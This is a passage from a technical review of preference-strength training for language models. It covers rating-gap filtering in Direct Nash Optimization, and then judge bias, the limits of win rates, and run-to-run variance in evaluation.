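A developer can also use preference strength before training by keeping only the pairs with a large rating gap. The loss then treats the remaining pairs alike. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied this filtering in Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method that repeatedly generates and rates new training pairs.

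In each of three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o supplied a sixth. GPT-4o then scored all six from 0 to 6. In the standard version, the preferred response in a pair had to score at least 5, and the rejected response had to score at least two points lower. The required gap was only one point when the Llama model's response beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly. The Llama model trained on the selected pairs with the DPO loss, then wrote new responses for the next round.

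Tsai and colleagues varied the required gap from one point to five. They measured the final model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. The starting model's win rate was 31.7%.

| Required gap | Pairs selected | Average score of rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
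| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Requiring a gap of five removed almost 99% of the pairs without lowering the win rate, which could mean that pairs with large gaps are much more informative than the rest. At 32 pairs per update, the remaining 1,815 pairs are enough for about 57 updates, not counting pairs that the method reused from earlier rounds.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model may instead need few pairs to learn what it can from this procedure. They kept the required gap at two points and varied the number of responses that the model wrote to each prompt. Seven responses gave 68,819 pairs and a win rate of 44.2%, while one response gave 6,733 pairs and a win rate of 44.9%, so reducing the data by 90% again did no harm. Tsai and colleagues could test whether the large gaps matter by training on 1,815 pairs chosen at random from the 148,764.

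Tsai and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Both the number of pairs and their mixture changed with the required gap. GPT-4o's responses were preferred in about 30% of pairs at gaps of one and two, and in 35% to 38% at larger gaps. Training stopped after at most 2,000 updates per round, so the model may not have used all the data when the required gap was small. They also had no run without a minimum gap. Rosset and colleagues, who introduced DNO in 2024, did compare filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped.

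Even if a large gap is useful, filtering may need only a rough measure of it. A filter selects pairs in which one response is clearly better, so it can work when the steps on the rating scale have unequal values. It may help mainly by removing pairs with unreliable labels. But it can't be used to train the model to treat one remaining pair as 100 times as important as another.

Filtering reduces training time but not labelling, because the annotator must rate the responses before the developer can discard any. A full run of DNO required about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write responses and half to rate them. Having human annotators rate everything to keep 1% would usually be wasteful.

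Meta converted preference-strength labels into margins for Llama 2's reward models. For Llama 3, according to Liu and colleagues, it used the labels to drop pairs with weaker preferences before ordinary binary training.

### Judges, win rates and repeated runs

AI models provided the evaluations in all of these studies, except in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment and for their held-out price labels. This is a particular problem when the judge is related to the source of the training labels. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o wrote some of the responses, rated all of them, served as the opponent in the test and judged the result. They cite a study by Li and colleagues, which measured how much a judge favours models that learned from related data. The average advantage was about 24% when the same model produced the data and judged the result, and 3% to 9% when the two models belonged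 to the same family.

When Tsai and colleagues used a larger Llama model instead of GPT-4o to rate the responses, the gain in win rate fell from 13.6 to 8.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's ratings may be more accurate, or GPT-4o may favour models trained on its ratings. The experiment can't separate these explanations because GPT-4o was the judge in both cases. Similar doubts apply whenever one AI model supplies the rating gaps and a related model judges the results.

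Most of the studies also measure success by win rate, which is ordinal. Suppose we compare a model trained with preference strength to one trained without it on 100 prompts. The first model gives the better answer on 40 prompts, and each improvement is worth 5. The second gives the better answer on the other 60, and each improvement is worth 1. The first model is better by $200-60=140$ in total, but its win rate is only 40%. A model can therefore get a lower win rate for making the trade-offs that strength labels are meant to teach. AlpacaEval's length adjustment doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for how much each answer matters.

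Whitfill and Slocum's price-weighted accuracy avoids the problem by giving important pairs more weight. Khorasani and colleagues report the average difference in reward alongside the win rate, and the two measures sometimes rank methods differently. On HelpSteer2, the method with margins of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 won only 49.3% of comparisons with DPO, but its average reward was 0.76 higher. It may have made fewer but larger improvements, or the judge's reward gaps may be wider on some prompts for reasons unrelated to importance. Human ratings might not settle the question either, because Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on ratings looked better when people evaluated it with ratings than with comparisons.

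The third weakness is that researchers usually train each model only once. Khorasani and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals don't include the variation between training runs. Testing the same trained model on 800 prompts instead of 400 wouldn't measure that variation either.

They did repeat three earlier versions of their method on the smaller model with a second random seed, which changes details such as the order of the data. The win rates against DPO changed by less than one percentage point. If other methods are equally stable, the 4.8-point advantage that margins gave the larger model is probably real. But the average reward differences in the same three comparisons rose from between 0.26 and 0.41 to between 0.83 and 0.86, so the size of an improvement is less certain than whether there is one.

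Other choices in training can matter more than the seed. Tsai and colleagues ran DNO three times with the same required gap of two points but different training code or configurations, and got win rates of 37.7%, 43.9% and 45.3%. These win rates span 7.6 points, while those for the five required gaps in their experiment span 2.4. Switching between two learning rates moved win rates against another opponent by 5 to 10 points. In Khorasani and colleagues' tests, an adaptive version of DPO that ignores the grades beat ordinary DPO 57.6% of the time on HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer3, with the larger model, it won only 8.7% of the time and wrote responses more than twice as long. A single comparison between a method that uses preference strength and one that doesn't may therefore mostly reflect which one had better settings.
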